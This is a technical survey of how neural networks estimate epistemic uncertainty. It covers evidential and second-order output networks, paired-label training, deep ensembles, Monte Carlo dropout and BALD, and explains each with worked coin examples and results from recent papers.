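A more direct remedy is to have the network output a second-order distribution over the probability of heads instead of a single probability. Training adjusts the spread of this distribution along with its mean. If this worked, one run of one network would give both a forecast and a measure of how well the training data support it, with no need to approximate a posterior over millions of parameters.

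### Networks with a second-order output

For a question with two possible answers, researchers normally use a beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and for a given mean it gets narrower as α + β grows. With α = β = 1 it is flat from 0 to 1, like the second-order distribution for the unknown coin, and with α = β = 1,000 it is a narrow peak around one half. A Bayesian who starts from the flat distribution and sees *h* heads and *t* tails ends up with α = *h* + 1 and β = *t* + 1, so the parameters are running counts of heads and tails that start at 1. The network needs only one extra output unit to produce both parameters. For more than two classes, the equivalent is a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter per class.

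*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) lists sixteen methods of this kind. The earliest, both from 2018, are Sensoy and colleagues' evidential deep learning and Malinin and Gales's prior networks. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2022) traces the evidential version to subjective logic, a formal system for opinions that carry a degree of doubt. Prior networks also train on out-of-distribution inputs, for which their loss favours a flat output. Amini and colleagues extended the approach to numerical predictions in 2020. Their method is the popular one whose formula, as Young observes, has falling uncertainty built in.

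### The obstacle, worked out for a coin

The training data contain outcomes but no distributions, so the loss has to compare a predicted distribution with a single outcome. Six of the sixteen methods score the mean of the distribution. The other ten score every probability in it and average the results.

Suppose a network outputs a distribution over a coin's probability of heads, and that distribution is symmetrical around one half. If the coin lands heads and only the distribution's mean is scored, the log loss is 1 bit whether the distribution is flat or a spike at one half. Because distributions with the same mean get the same loss, the spread at the end of training depends on accidents such as the network's random starting values.

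Averaging the loss does distinguish between spreads, but it favours the wrong one. The average log loss is 1.44 bits for the flat distribution, 1.04 bits for α = β = 10 and 1 bit for the spike. Squared error makes the reason plain. If *m* is the mean of the distribution, the average squared error after heads is

E[(1 − θ)²] = (1 − m)² + Var(θ)

and the variance term is the same after tails. This variance is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty under squared error, so the loss charges the network for exactly the quantity its designers want it to report. The cheapest output is always a spike at the observed frequency, after two tosses as much as after two thousand. Jensen's inequality extends this result to log loss and every other convex loss.

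Designers therefore usually add a regularisation term that penalises outputs for differing from the flat distribution. In a common version, the loss for each training example becomes

average log loss + λ × (Kullback–Leibler divergence from the flat distribution)

where the designer chooses the weight λ. For an input that landed heads in a fraction *f* of its tosses, the best output is then a beta distribution with

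α = 1 + f/λ and β = 1 + (1 − f)/λ

The number of tosses doesn't appear in either formula. Take inputs A and B from the coin example, which both landed heads half the time. The standard deviation of θ in the best output is:

| Training loss | Input A (2 tosses) | Input B (2,000 tosses) |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss of the mean | anything possible | anything possible |
| Average log loss | 0 | 0 |
| Average log loss, λ = 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
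| Average log loss, λ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bayes' rule from a flat start | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Setting λ to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of tosses, would give the Bayesian answer. But A needs a λ of 1/2 and B needs 1/2,000, and the loss has one λ for all inputs. A designer who already knew how much data lay behind each prediction wouldn't need the network to report it. (A real network generalises between similar inputs, so its outputs won't follow these formulas exactly.)

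### How general the obstacle is

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, proved broader versions of these results. In the coin setting, they require a loss to make the reported uncertainty fall on average and the output approach the true chance of heads as tosses accumulate. An averaged convex loss fails because its best output is a spike from the start. With regularisation, too small a λ has the same effect, and too large a λ stops the output from approaching the true chance. They acknowledge that their theorems may not cover some values of λ between their two bounds, though they think tighter proofs could narrow the gap.

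They also computed the best outputs for simulated coins, using squared error, and measured the spread as an entropy that runs from 0 for a spike to 9.97 bits for a flat distribution. After ten tosses of a fair coin, the average entropy was 0 with λ = 0.00001, 7.4 bits with λ = 0.1, and 9.96 bits with λ = 10, so the designer's choice of λ could move the entropy across almost the whole range. The figures were similar for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time. With λ = 1 and 1,000 tosses, the two coins' entropies were 6.3 and 6.4 bits. After that many tosses, a Bayesian's distribution for the 5% coin would be less than half as wide as the one for the fair coin, so its entropy would be about 1.2 bits lower.

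The entropies fell as the number of tosses grew, by about 1.7 bits for most tenfold increases. Applying the penalty once to the whole dataset gives this rate, but the loss in the paper's analysis applies it to every toss. The simulation therefore makes the method look better than the theory does.

These theorems concern particular losses, but Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) argue in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that a better loss cannot be found. Log loss and squared error are strictly proper for ordinary forecasts, which means that a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% minimises her expected loss only by saying 70%. Under a strictly proper second-order loss, she would minimise her expected loss only by reporting her actual beliefs about θ.

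A loss that depends only on a forecaster's report and one outcome can't make an honest report of uncertainty the single best report for every forecaster. Suppose an ignorant forecaster finds every bias of a coin equally plausible, while an informed one knows that the coin is fair. Both expect heads half the time, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. If a flat distribution over the coin's possible biases is the single best report for the ignorant forecaster, it is also the single best report for the informed one, who ought to report a spike at one half.

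The formal theorem in the 2023 paper makes a stronger claim, which is too strong. It states that, under either of two sets of conditions, no loss can make an honest report even tie for best. Squared error on the mean is a counterexample, because it satisfies one of those sets and never penalises an honest report. But it also never rewards an honest report over a dishonest one with the same mean, so the practical conclusion still holds. Bengs and colleagues infer that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and start from a prior, because no dataset contains examples of a true second-order distribution.

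### Tests of evidential methods

To test whether trained networks behave as the theory predicts, Jürgens and colleagues trained an ordinary network 100 times, each time on a fresh sample from the same source, and used the spread of its 100 predictions as a reference. A second-order network of the same design should ideally report that spread after training on a single sample. The training inputs were numbers between 0 and 0.5, the true chance of a positive label varied between 50% and 90%, and each sample had 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. They compared the second-order networks' outputs with the reference on inputs from 0 to 1, so half the range had no training data.

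With an averaged loss and no regularisation, the network reported almost no uncertainty at any sample size. Its α and β were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data, as expected if the best output is an infinitely narrow spike. With a loss on the mean, 40 runs on the same 1,000 examples produced very different values of α and β. Regularisation made both kinds of training more stable, but the reported spread stayed far from the reference, especially where there were no data. The gap was relatively large for all six values of λ tested, from 0 to 0.5.

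The reference is open to question. Jürgens and colleagues don't present it as the true epistemic uncertainty, and in the empty half of the range, 100 retrained networks may agree simply because they share a design. This weakens the comparison there, but a method whose reported uncertainty changes from run to run on the same data is still flawed. Their theorem on regularised losses establishes only that some λ gives the wrong spread at some input, which leaves open whether a well-chosen λ could come close. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), a concurrent critique, interprets the theorem in the same limited way.

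The main defence of evidential methods is that many users don't need the uncertainty scores to be meaningful in themselves. A system can detect out-of-distribution inputs as long as it scores them higher than familiar ones, and Jürgens and colleagues accept that evidential methods do this well. They suggest that the scores may measure how densely the training data cover the region around an input, but want more research before drawing that conclusion.

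This seems a fair defence of a detector, but it gives up the claim to measure epistemic uncertainty, and a hospital that refers patients when the expected benefit exceeds the fee needs a number it can compare with the fee. A developer also can't find the right λ by checking ordinary held-out data, because with one label per input the same losses again either ignore the spread or favour having no spread. She could adjust λ until the model flags a collection of strange inputs, but the value she chose would depend on which inputs she had collected.

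### Two labels for the same input

The impossibility argument assumes that the loss depends on a single toss. It fails with two tosses of the same coin, because the chance of two heads is the average of θ², which equals the square of θ's mean plus its variance. For "kichwa", two tosses correspond to asking two Swahili speakers, who will always agree.

| | Two heads | Two tails | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
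| Fair coin | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Unknown coin | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| "Kichwa" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Subtracting the squared mean, 1/4, from the chance of two heads gives the three epistemic variances, 0, 1/12 and 1/4. Ordinary log loss is strictly proper for predictions about pairs of tosses, so it rewards a model for getting these variances right.

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, illustrate this with a model that gives each X-ray in a group a 50% chance of needing a cast. If every scan is ambiguous, two doctors judging independently will disagree half the time. If half the scans clearly need a cast and half clearly don't, but the model can't tell them apart, the doctors will always agree.

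Epistemic uncertainty here means the spread of the true probabilities across inputs that the model treats alike. It includes errors that a Bayesian method would miss if its hypothesis space were too narrow. In the barometer town, mornings with low and middling readings get the same forecast, which settles at 65%. If the town pairs these mornings so that both have the same reading, both will be wet 44.5% of the time. If every such morning had a 65% chance of being wet, the figure would be 0.65² = 42.25%. The difference, 0.0225, is the variance of the true chances, 80% and 50%.

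Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a training method. Their model predicts one label, then sees it and predicts the other. They compare this to a student peeking at a neighbour's answer, which helps only a student who doesn't already know. For the fair coin, seeing one head leaves the forecast for the other toss at 1/2. For the unknown coin it rises to 2/3, and for kichwa to 1. Once the model is in use, no second label is necessary. The user feeds the model's own answer *y* back to it as if an expert had given it, and computes

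epistemic variance = p(y) × (p(y again | y) − p(y))

which gives 0, 1/12 and 1/4 for the three cases. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated on pairs exactly when its single predictions are calibrated and its reported variances and covariances match the spread of the true probabilities. A small variance then limits the error. If the model reports a variance of 0.0005 for a group of coins, at least 95% of them have a true chance of heads within 10 percentage points of the forecast.

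Johnson and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label, and they used half the photographs for evaluation. The best pair-trained network's average estimate of epistemic variance was 0.054, close to its actual squared error of 0.052. An evidential network's estimate was 0.053, but its actual error was 0.430. The researchers then made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each picture. The pair-trained network's estimate rose to 0.153 (actual error 0.150), while the evidential network's fell to 0.031 (actual error 0.418). All the networks trained on the same labels, and the pair-trained network's only additional information was which labels belonged together.

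The evidential network was also less accurate (88.5% against 94.9%), so some of its trouble came from poor fitting. With pair training, the networks sometimes overfitted and produced negative variances, which are impossible, so Johnson and colleagues added a penalty to discourage this.

In another experiment, a small transformer learned to make true statements about the digits of π by training on pairs of statements about the same digit. The ratio p(*y*)/p(*y* again | *y*) serves as a confidence score, and for a calibrated model, one minus its average is an upper limit on the rate of false statements. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, the score was 0.53 for the statement that the digit is even and 0.094 for the statement that it is spelled S-E-V-E-N. Someone with no idea which of the ten digits it was would assign 0.5 and 0.1. The false-statement rate usually stayed within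 the limit, but garbled statements occasionally produced meaningless scores above 10,000.

A third experiment used paths across a frozen lake, where the expert always knew which patch was unsafe but the model saw it only half the time. If the model had simply imitated the expert, it would have crossed at random when the patch was hidden. Instead, it went around the lake because it rejected any path whose score was far from 1.

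### More than two labels, and more than one input

Two labels determine the variance of the true probabilities but not the whole shape of their distribution. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 21.1% or 78.9%, with equal probability. Pairs of tosses from such coins have the same distribution as pairs from the unknown coin, although the average entropy of a toss is 0.74 bits for these coins and 0.72 bits for the unknown coin. A difference appears only with four tosses of each coin, and even then the chance of four heads is 19.4% for these coins and 20% for the unknown coin.

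Ahdritz and colleagues generalise the idea to any number *k* of labels per input. A model is higher-order calibrated if, among the inputs to which it assigns a given second-order distribution, the true label probabilities follow that distribution. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is then correct on average over those inputs, without any assumption about the data-generating process. The gap between a model and higher-order calibration can shrink at a rate of 1/√*k* as *k* grows. Two labels per input are enough if variance is the measure of uncertainty, but entropy generally needs more. The number of examples needed to calibrate an existing model grows as the number of classes to the power *k*. With ten classes, going from two labels to five raises that factor from 100 to 100,000.

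The guarantee holds only on average, over inputs that resemble the training data. It doesn't cover any individual scan, or kinds of input that nobody has labelled. In Young's box with two buttons, any number of labels for the left button would give no information about the right one. Paired labels therefore don't replace out-of-distribution detection, the task on which evidential methods perform best.

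Predictions about several different inputs can also reveal epistemic uncertainty, if the same unknown fact affects all of them. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) shows that several kinds of decision require accurate joint predictions, which give the probability of a whole set of outcomes, and that accurate predictions for one input at a time are not enough. These decisions include choosing a combination of items and repeatedly choosing between options while learning what reward each one gives. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) scored learning methods on both kinds of prediction, using artificial problems generated by a simple neural network. Some popular Bayesian methods predicted single outcomes accurately but did poorly on joint predictions, and performance in later decisions depended on the quality of the joint predictions.

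When a joint score is the training loss for a single problem with one label per input, the joint prediction with the lowest expected loss is the product of the true probabilities, which is what a learner with nothing left to find out would predict. Joint predictions that reflect the learner's ignorance have the lowest loss on average over many problems, as with the networks that trained on thousands of different coins.

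### What paired labels cost

A developer with a fixed labelling budget can cover only half as many inputs if each one needs two labels. This may be affordable where people supply the labels, and companies that train a small model to imitate a large one can get as many labels as they like from the large model. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting pairs only for fine-tuning, the last and smallest stage of training. For yes-or-no questions, a separate set of pairs can also be used to correct the reported variance of a finished model. If the model's forecast is *p̂* and the true chance is *p*, the product (*y*₁ − *p̂*)(*y*₂ − *p̂*) averages exactly (*p* − *p̂*)². On a low morning in the barometer town, where the forecast is 55% and the truth 80%, that is 0.0625, which is the part of the 0.2225 expected loss that comes from ignorance. Individual products are very noisy, though, and Johnson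 and colleagues used a million pairs to illustrate the resulting confidence intervals.

Some labels can't be repeated. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of health outcomes, which happen once per patient. In the barometer example, mornings can be paired because the same reading recurs, but no two patients have identical records. Asking two doctors for a prognosis produces two labels, but these measure how much doctors disagree. If both doctors learned the same mistaken rule, they will agree, and a model trained on their answers will report no epistemic uncertainty about a patient even though its prediction and both prognoses are wrong.

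## How well ensembles and approximate Bayesian methods measure epistemic uncertainty

Most datasets have only one label per input, so researchers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty from the differences between several models trained on the same data. The models should make similar predictions where the data are sufficient to determine the answer, but may differ where they are not.

### From several predictions to two numbers

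The standard version is the deep ensemble, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017. For a question with a fixed set of answers, it works like this:

1. Train several copies of one network (the ensemble's members) on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples.
2. Run a new input through every member and record the probabilities each one gives.
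3. Average the probabilities. The entropy of this average is the total uncertainty.
4. Calculate the entropy of each member's own prediction, and average these entropies. This is the aleatoric number.
5. Subtract the aleatoric number from the total. The remainder is the epistemic number.

The calculation is the entropy split from the coin examples, with a handful of networks in place of a whole second-order distribution.

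Monte Carlo dropout gets its predictions from a single network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's internal units at each training step, and developers normally stop using it once training ends. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the same input through the network many times, and treating each run as a member of an ensemble. This avoids training five or ten networks, and they justified it as an approximation to Bayesian inference.

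Here are two ensembles of three members, each predicting the chance that the answer to some question is "yes":

| Members' predictions | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

When all the members of an ensemble predict 0.5, their average entropy is 1 bit, which equals the total uncertainty, so none of it counts as epistemic. If three members instead predict 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, the total is still 1 bit, but their average entropy is only 0.52 bits, because the predictions of 0.05 and 0.95 have an entropy of 0.29 bits each. The other 0.48 bits count as epistemic. With variance instead of entropy, the same three predictions give an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.115 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.135.

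For a numerical prediction, each ensemble member outputs a mean and a variance. The average of the variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty. If three members forecast 18, 20 and 22 degrees, each with a variance of 4, the aleatoric estimate is 4 and the epistemic estimate is about 2.7.

These numbers depend on the assumption that the members are random draws from the posterior. Even if that holds, a small ensemble understates the posterior's spread. On average, the variance of *M* draws is (*M* − 1)/*M* of the posterior's variance, or two thirds for three members and four fifths for five.

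A toy case shows how badly the assumption can fail for dropout. Suppose a network has one internal unit, dropout switches it off 10% of the time, and the target output is always 10. Squared error is lowest when the network outputs 10 with the unit on and 0 with it off. The standard deviation across runs is therefore 3, however many examples the network has trained on. A larger network can reduce this spread by producing the output from many units, but that reduction doesn't depend on the number of examples either.

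Distance- and density-based methods need only one network and one run. They measure how far an input's embedding, a list of numbers the network computes on the way to its prediction, lies from the embeddings of the training examples. The Mahalanobis method fits bell-shaped clusters to the training embeddings after training, while deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) learns the cluster centres during training. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) also constrains the network so that very different inputs keep different embeddings. These scores have no natural scale, so subtracting one from a total uncertainty in bits is meaningless. Kirchhof and colleagues point out in *Position*, a 2025 paper on language-model agents, that the values depend on how the designer normalises the density and how fast the designer expects uncertainty to grow with distance.

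### Whether the two numbers measure different things

In their 2017 vision experiments, Kendall and Gal estimated epistemic uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and aleatoric uncertainty with an extra network output. Only the epistemic estimate rose on unfamiliar data, which suggested that the two are easy to separate. Bickford Smith and colleagues consider this misleading as a general rule. The aleatoric estimate is the output of a trained network, and there is no guarantee of how it will behave far from the training data.

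Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested the separation on a much larger scale. They reimplemented nineteen methods, twelve of which estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and ran them on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. For each of the twelve, they ranked the test images by each estimate. The rank correlations between the two estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, eleven of the twelve methods had correlations of at least 0.93.

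Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should correlate somewhat on ImageNet. Ambiguous photographs have high aleatoric uncertainty, and ImageNet contains relatively few of them, so a network trained on it should also have the highest epistemic uncertainty about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

The mutual information formula may account for some of the rest. Suppose two ensemble members give an answer probabilities of 62% and 38% on an ambiguous image, and 99.4% and 98.4% on a clear one. In both cases the higher member's odds are about 2.7 times the lower member's, so the networks' raw outputs differ by the same amount. But the mutual information is 0.042 bits for the ambiguous image and 0.0017 bits for the clear one. Mutual information correctly measures how much the disagreement matters for the prediction, but this means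 the epistemic number tends to be high wherever the aleatoric number is, even if the members' raw outputs differ equally everywhere.

Mucsányi and colleagues also tested the uncertainty estimates on practical tasks. For epistemic uncertainty, the task was to distinguish ordinary photographs from mildly corrupted ones. The Mahalanobis method did best, but the researchers had tuned it on corruptions of the same strength, and its lead disappeared at the next level up. DDU, which relies on a similar idea, came last with a score of 0.675, where random guessing scores 0.5. For ensembles and similar methods, disagreement was often not the most useful summary of the predictions. The best of these methods, a network with several output layers, did no better than an ordinary single network when the researchers used the epistemic value from the formula.

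Blurred photographs are an imperfect test of epistemic uncertainty. Blurring makes a photograph unfamiliar to the model, but it also removes detail that helps identify the object, so a correct estimate of aleatoric uncertainty should rise too.

Mucsányi and colleagues also compared each method's aleatoric uncertainty scores with how much human labellers disagreed about each image. Nearly all the methods had correlations between 0.37 and 0.46, though nobody knows how high a perfect method could score. The Mahalanobis scores had no relation to human disagreement, which the researchers regard as an advantage. Their correlation with the entropy of an ordinary network was only 0.15, so the two can be paired with little overlap. This evidence suggests that someone who needs both kinds of uncertainty should build a separate tool for each rather than split one total into two parts.

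The choice of method mattered much less when the task was to refuse the most uncertain cases. Almost every method did well, and only a few beat an ordinary network's own probabilities. On ImageNet, the scores still distinguished right answers from wrong ones when severe corruption cut accuracy below 25%, but on CIFAR-10 they got worse as accuracy fell. The ranking of methods differed substantially between the datasets on nine of the thirteen tasks, so a method that does best on CIFAR-10's small photographs may not do best elsewhere. Both datasets involve classification, and the networks had trained on plenty of data, which may have left little epistemic uncertainty to measure.

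### Choosing what to label

An imprecise score can still be useful for choosing which data to label. BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) selects the unlabelled input with the highest mutual information. In the table above, it would select the case where the ensemble members disagree, while total entropy would rate both cases equally.

Researchers have often interpreted the BALD score as the amount by which unlimited data would reduce the uncertainty of a prediction. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested this interpretation with models simple enough for exact Bayesian updating, trained on 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 observations, and repeated each experiment 50 times. The score could be far off when there were few observations, because it relied on future data simulated from a model that was still inaccurate. The error shrank with more observations. Results from two earlier studies, one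 by Wimmer and colleagues, suggest that with little data, assuming that all the uncertainty would vanish would have been more accurate than using the score.

A coin example shows how far the BALD score can be from the long-run reduction in predictive entropy. A learner who starts with every bias equally plausible and sees one head will give the next toss a 67% chance of heads. This forecast has an entropy of 0.92 bits and a BALD score of 0.20 bits. If the coin is actually fair, endless tosses will bring the forecast to 50% and raise its entropy to 1 bit, a reduction of −0.08 bits. The BALD score is much closer to 0.12 bits, the average amount by which one more toss of the fair coin would reduce the entropy of the learner's distribution over the bias.

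Bickford Smith and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, though they don't claim that it holds in every setting. The pattern fits their explanation of why BALD beats total entropy in active learning, where success depends on how much the model learns from the next few labels. Active learning also needs only the order of the scores, so an error that affects all of them equally does no harm. BALD is not the best available rule, however, because it favors inputs that are informative about any parameter, including parameters that don't affect the predictions the user cares about. Scoring inputs by how much they would improve those predictions can work better.

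### When every member learns to hedge

The members of an ensemble can all make the same prediction even when epistemic uncertainty is high. Young proves this with the two-button box. Suppose the right button displays the wrong digit 10% of the time, and each network trains on many boxes, each with its own hidden digit. For each box, the network receives the results of some left presses and must predict what the right button will display. The left presses carry no information about the hidden digit, so predicting 50% minimizes log loss, and every well-trained network does so regardless of its seed.

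Every member of the ensemble then predicts 50%, which the formula counts as 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. Members drawn from the true posterior would predict 10% half the time and 90% the other half, giving the correct split of 0.47 aleatoric and 0.53 epistemic bits. Good training removes the disagreement between members, because a network that predicts 10% or 90% has a higher log loss than one that predicts 50%.

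Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem and repeated the experiment ten times. The average disagreement fell from 0.33 bits after 10 training steps to 0.0005 bits after 30,000, while the true value stayed at 0.53 bits. The estimate was too low from the start and became less accurate as the networks improved.

The theorem requires networks that can represent the ideal forecast, training that reaches it, and an objective for which that forecast is the only optimum. These conditions fit networks that train on an endless supply of new tasks, such as prior-data fitted networks. They fit a typical deep ensemble less well, because it trains on one fixed dataset that may not cover large parts of the input space, and its members need not agree there.

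### When disagreement comes from the starting weights

Young's other theorem covers the opposite case, in which many settings of the weights fit the data exactly. For example, suppose a model with two weights predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and is trained on the single example *x* = (1, 0) with the answer 3. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, moves *w*₁ to 3. It never changes *w*₂, because *w*₂ doesn't affect the prediction for that example. For the new input (1, 1), each ensemble member therefore predicts 3 plus the random initial value of its *w*₂.

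If the developer draws starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 10, the members' predictions have that same standard deviation. The correct standard deviation depends on what was plausible for *w*₂ before training. For someone whose prior for *w*₂ has a standard deviation of 1, it is 1, so the ensemble that uses 0.1 understates the variance by a factor of 100, and the one that uses 10 overstates it by the same factor.

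In general, the ensemble's variance for an input *x* is

α² × (squared length of the part of *x* that the training inputs don't cover)

where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights. The Bayesian answer has the same form, with the standard deviation of the prior in place of α. Young checked the formula on models with 60 weights and 20 examples, using 256 members and eleven values of α between about 0.03 and 10. The median error was 1.9%, and the ensemble's variance matched the correct one only where α happened to equal the prior's standard deviation.

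According to the formula, for a fixed α the ensemble still ranks inputs in the same order as the Bayesian calculation, although the scale of its estimates is arbitrary. The order matches because the epistemic uncertainty comes from exactly the part of *x* that the data don't cover.

The result also applies only to linear models, noise-free data, and training that continues until the model fits the data exactly. Large networks change their internal features during training, and developers often stop early or penalise large weights, either of which alters the spread. Young expects practical ensembles to fall somewhere between the cases the two theorems describe but doesn't prove it. Ian Osband and colleagues described a remedy in 2018, drawing the starting weights from the prior and anchoring training to them. Under suitable conditions, the members then become true posterior samples, though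 the developer still has to choose the prior.

### Ensembles that agree in practice

Experiments with graph neural networks suggest that the members of an ensemble can disagree too little in practice. Graph neural networks make predictions about connected data such as road maps or molecules. The common "message-passing" kind updates its description of each point by combining it with the descriptions of neighbouring points. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, trained ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets.

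One task was to predict traffic speeds at unmeasured points on a road network:

| Method | Average log loss (lower is better) | Typical error in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Same forecast everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than a constant forecast, but its log loss was much worse because it was far too confident. The Gaussian process's uncertainty grew with distance from the measured points, whereas the ensemble's was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at training points.

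This was the worst case. On the other datasets, the ensembles generally beat a constant forecast but were only slightly better than a single network. In classification, they gave the correct answers less than 1% more probability than a single network did, compared with about 20% more in well-known vision experiments. For numerical predictions, the gain was typically about 5%, again compared with about 20% in vision. Ensembles of ten networks did no better than ensembles of five, and the gains were no larger on unfamiliar data.

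Vieira and colleagues call this "epistemic collapse" and link it to message passing, which smooths out differences between neighbouring points and so limits how much the networks can disagree. Small gains alone would not prove that the ensembles missed epistemic uncertainty, since there may have been little to find. The traffic result is stronger evidence that they missed some, though part of the overconfidence there came from each network's own estimate of the noise. The study covers only message-passing networks, so it doesn't show that ensembles of image classifiers have the same problem.

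### The case for ensembles

*Epistemic Deep Learning* describes deep ensembles as still among the leading methods for estimating predictive uncertainty, but also lists the common criticisms that they use a lot of memory, take a lot of computation to train and have weak theoretical foundations. Jain and Bates (2025) try to supply the missing theory in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*.

Jain and Bates study the bootstrap, a statistical method that refits a model to many randomly reweighted copies of its dataset. They prove that, as the data grow, the ratio of the disagreement among the refitted models to the Bayesian mutual information approaches 1. They then divide this disagreement into a part due to reweighting the data and a part due to the random seeds used in training. A deep ensemble includes only the randomness from seeds. Across several classification tasks, they find that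 the seeds contribute most of the total, so an ensemble captures most of what the bootstrap would measure, while the bootstrap requires much more computation.

The proof assumes that the model can represent the truth and that the data determine a single best setting of the parameters. Under these assumptions, perfect training reaches that setting from any seed, so the seeds contribute no epistemic uncertainty, and all of it is in the part that a deep ensemble omits. Large networks violate the assumption of a single best setting, which is why seeds dominate in the experiments. The bootstrap is then not guaranteed to equal the mutual information.

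The coins from the discussion of standard training show the difference. Suppose a flexible model treats each input separately and trains until its loss stops falling. The standard deviation of the predicted chance of heads is:

| Input | Deep ensemble | Bootstrap | Bayes' rule from a flat start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 2 tosses | 0 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 heads in 2,000 tosses | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
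| 3 heads in 3 tosses | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Never tossed | depends on the starting weights | depends on the starting weights | 0.29 |

When a deep ensemble is trained on coin tosses, every member learns the same observed frequencies, so the ensemble cannot distinguish two tosses from two thousand. The bootstrap can, but it fails when every toss has the same result, because reweighting three heads cannot produce a tail. Real networks share what they learn between similar inputs. Members of an ensemble may do this differently, and their useful disagreement has to come from those differences.

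### Parameters that the data cannot pin down

Large networks violate the assumption of one best parameter setting for reasons unrelated to ignorance about the answer. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, shows this for networks with one hidden layer. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, changes the order of the parameters but not the predictions. Five different units can be arranged in 120 ways, and no amount of data can distinguish between these arrangements.

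A network with more units than it needs can also represent the same function in many ways. Suppose the true function needs one unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 2, which multiplies positive inputs by 4. Two units can produce the same output if one has both weights equal to 1, which contributes 1 to the multiplier, and the other has both equal to √3, which contributes 3. The squared weights sum to 8 in both cases, so a standard penalty on large weights doesn't favour either solution. The same is true of any other way to split the 4 between the two units, so the posterior over the weights stays spread out even with unlimited data.

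Rügamer confirmed this using 64 to 16,384 examples generated by a network with five hidden units. When the model was the correct size, its predictions converged on the true function as the number of examples increased, but the variance of its weights did not fall. When the calculation covered only one arrangement of the units, that variance vanished too. Measuring epistemic uncertainty by the spread of a network's weights would therefore never show that the network had learned the function. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout avoid this error because they compare predictions.

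This problem is the reverse of the one with Young's right button, where the prediction stays uncertain no matter how much ordinary data arrives. It still matters for algorithms that work directly with weights. In continual learning, for example, a network is trained on one task after another, using methods that limit changes to the weights that earlier tasks depend on. Rügamer found that the leftover variance distorted estimates of which weights were important and made the network too resistant to change, and that correcting for it helped.

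Rügamer's analysis also gives ensembles some support. If the model has exactly the right size and the data are unlimited, a deep ensemble has the same distribution over weights as the true posterior. This support is weak because, under those conditions, the predictions have no epistemic uncertainty left to measure. Rügamer also started a sampling method from each trained member, exploring nearby weights in proportion to their posterior probability. On small datasets, this gave better predictive uncertainty than the plain ensemble, but it requires extra computation for each member, and the tests used very small networks.

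### Using a disagreement score and checking it

A disagreement score is best suited to ranking. It can help decide which inputs to label next or show to a person first, and neither task requires an accurate value in bits. Deciding whether a referral is worth its fee does require an accurate value, and the experiments above give little reason to trust an ensemble's score for that purpose. High disagreement shows that something other than the data is determining the answer. Low disagreement is weaker evidence, because members can agree when they share knowledge, but also when they share a design or all give hedged predictions.

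The simplest check is to compare the ensemble's disagreement score with the entropy of one ordinary network on the task at hand. If the ensemble doesn't do better, it isn't worth five times the training. Another check is to change the scale of the starting weights, the dropout rate or the length of training while keeping the data fixed. If the score changes a great deal while accuracy doesn't, it is largely measuring those settings, since the data are the same. Developers can also remove one kind of input from the training data, then see whether disagreement rises on those inputs and falls again when they are restored.

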